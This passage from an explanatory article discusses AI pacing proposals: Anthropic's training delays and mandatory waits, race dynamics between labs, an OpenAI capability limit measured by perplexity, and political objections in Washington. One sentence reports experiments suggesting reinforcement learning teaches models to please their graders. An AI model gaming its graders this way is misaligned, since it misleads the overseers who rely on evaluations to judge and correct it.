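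The postponed pre-training shows that a company can give up a noticeable commercial advantage while delaying dangerous capabilities very little. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this figure slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers would keep working in the meantime, so they could start the later run with better methods.

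The repeated wait has more effect because it slows the research itself, but critics consider it far too short. The mathematician Olle Häggström imagines that dangerously powerful models are only six generations of Claude away, in which case six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

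### Why a shared wait costs less

A wait that applies to everyone can leave the order of the race unchanged. Suppose company A is 30 days ahead of company B, and that a wait of 75 days delays a company's next model by the full 75 days:

| Who waits | A's position | A's task length compared with B's |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 days ahead | 1.21 times as long |
| Only A | 45 days behind | 0.75 times as long |
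| Both | 30 days ahead | 1.21 times as long |

If both wait 75 days to do safety work, their next models arrive 75 days later, but neither loses ground to the other. If only A waits, it falls another 75 days behind with each generation. This is why Amodei can ask for a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days while offering to wait only 14 days alone. The day before Amodei's announcement, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

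The result depends on which models the law delays. Anthropic's trial covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If a law used these words and meant the frontier of the whole industry, company A would have to wait before using its record-breaking model for research, while company B could use a slightly weaker one immediately. B would catch up, and being first would become a disadvantage. A rule that compared each company's new model with its own previous one would treat them more equally.

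A rule that applies to every company also needs inspection, because a company that secretly used its new model for research would gain up to 75 days on every competitor that followed the rule, and outsiders might not notice. The evaluators Amodei wants inside companies could check what researchers were running. Anthropic has already begun working with some evaluators, and he notes that a White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry.

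On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on capability instead. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only when they can show adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Unlike a wait, which lets the leading company keep its lead, a limit makes it stop while others catch up. A limit would therefore disadvantage the strongest company most, unless it could also be the first to prove that its safeguards were adequate.

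They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

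The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at coding or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so companies could keep improving their models while staying within the limit. Some experiments also suggest that this kind of training teaches models to please their graders. A limit based on perplexity alone might therefore slow the safer part of development but not reinforcement learning, the more dangerous part.

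### Objections in Washington

A shared wait of any length needs a government to enforce it or a very reliable agreement between companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that large companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competition. Sceptics had already raised a similar suspicion earlier in 2026, when Anthropic called for a pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. They told Scientific American that such warnings could be a business strategy.

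The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Anthropic could easily afford a $10 million risk assessment, but the expense might ruin a small competitor, so lawmakers would need to exempt small developers. The waiting period mostly restrains companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. Amodei also opposes using a federal law to stop states from going further or to protect companies from lawsuits, though a company seeking protection would probably want both.

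Trump's position has varied. The Associated Press reported in September that he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". So far his government has accepted a voluntary accord and a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which hardly delay American companies.

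Trump's condition about China resembles the one in Anthropic's policy, with countries in place of companies. If only American developers had to wait, they could lose part of their lead over Chinese ones. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and he wants stricter controls on chip exports to protect it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead could last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would let American companies resume only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing.
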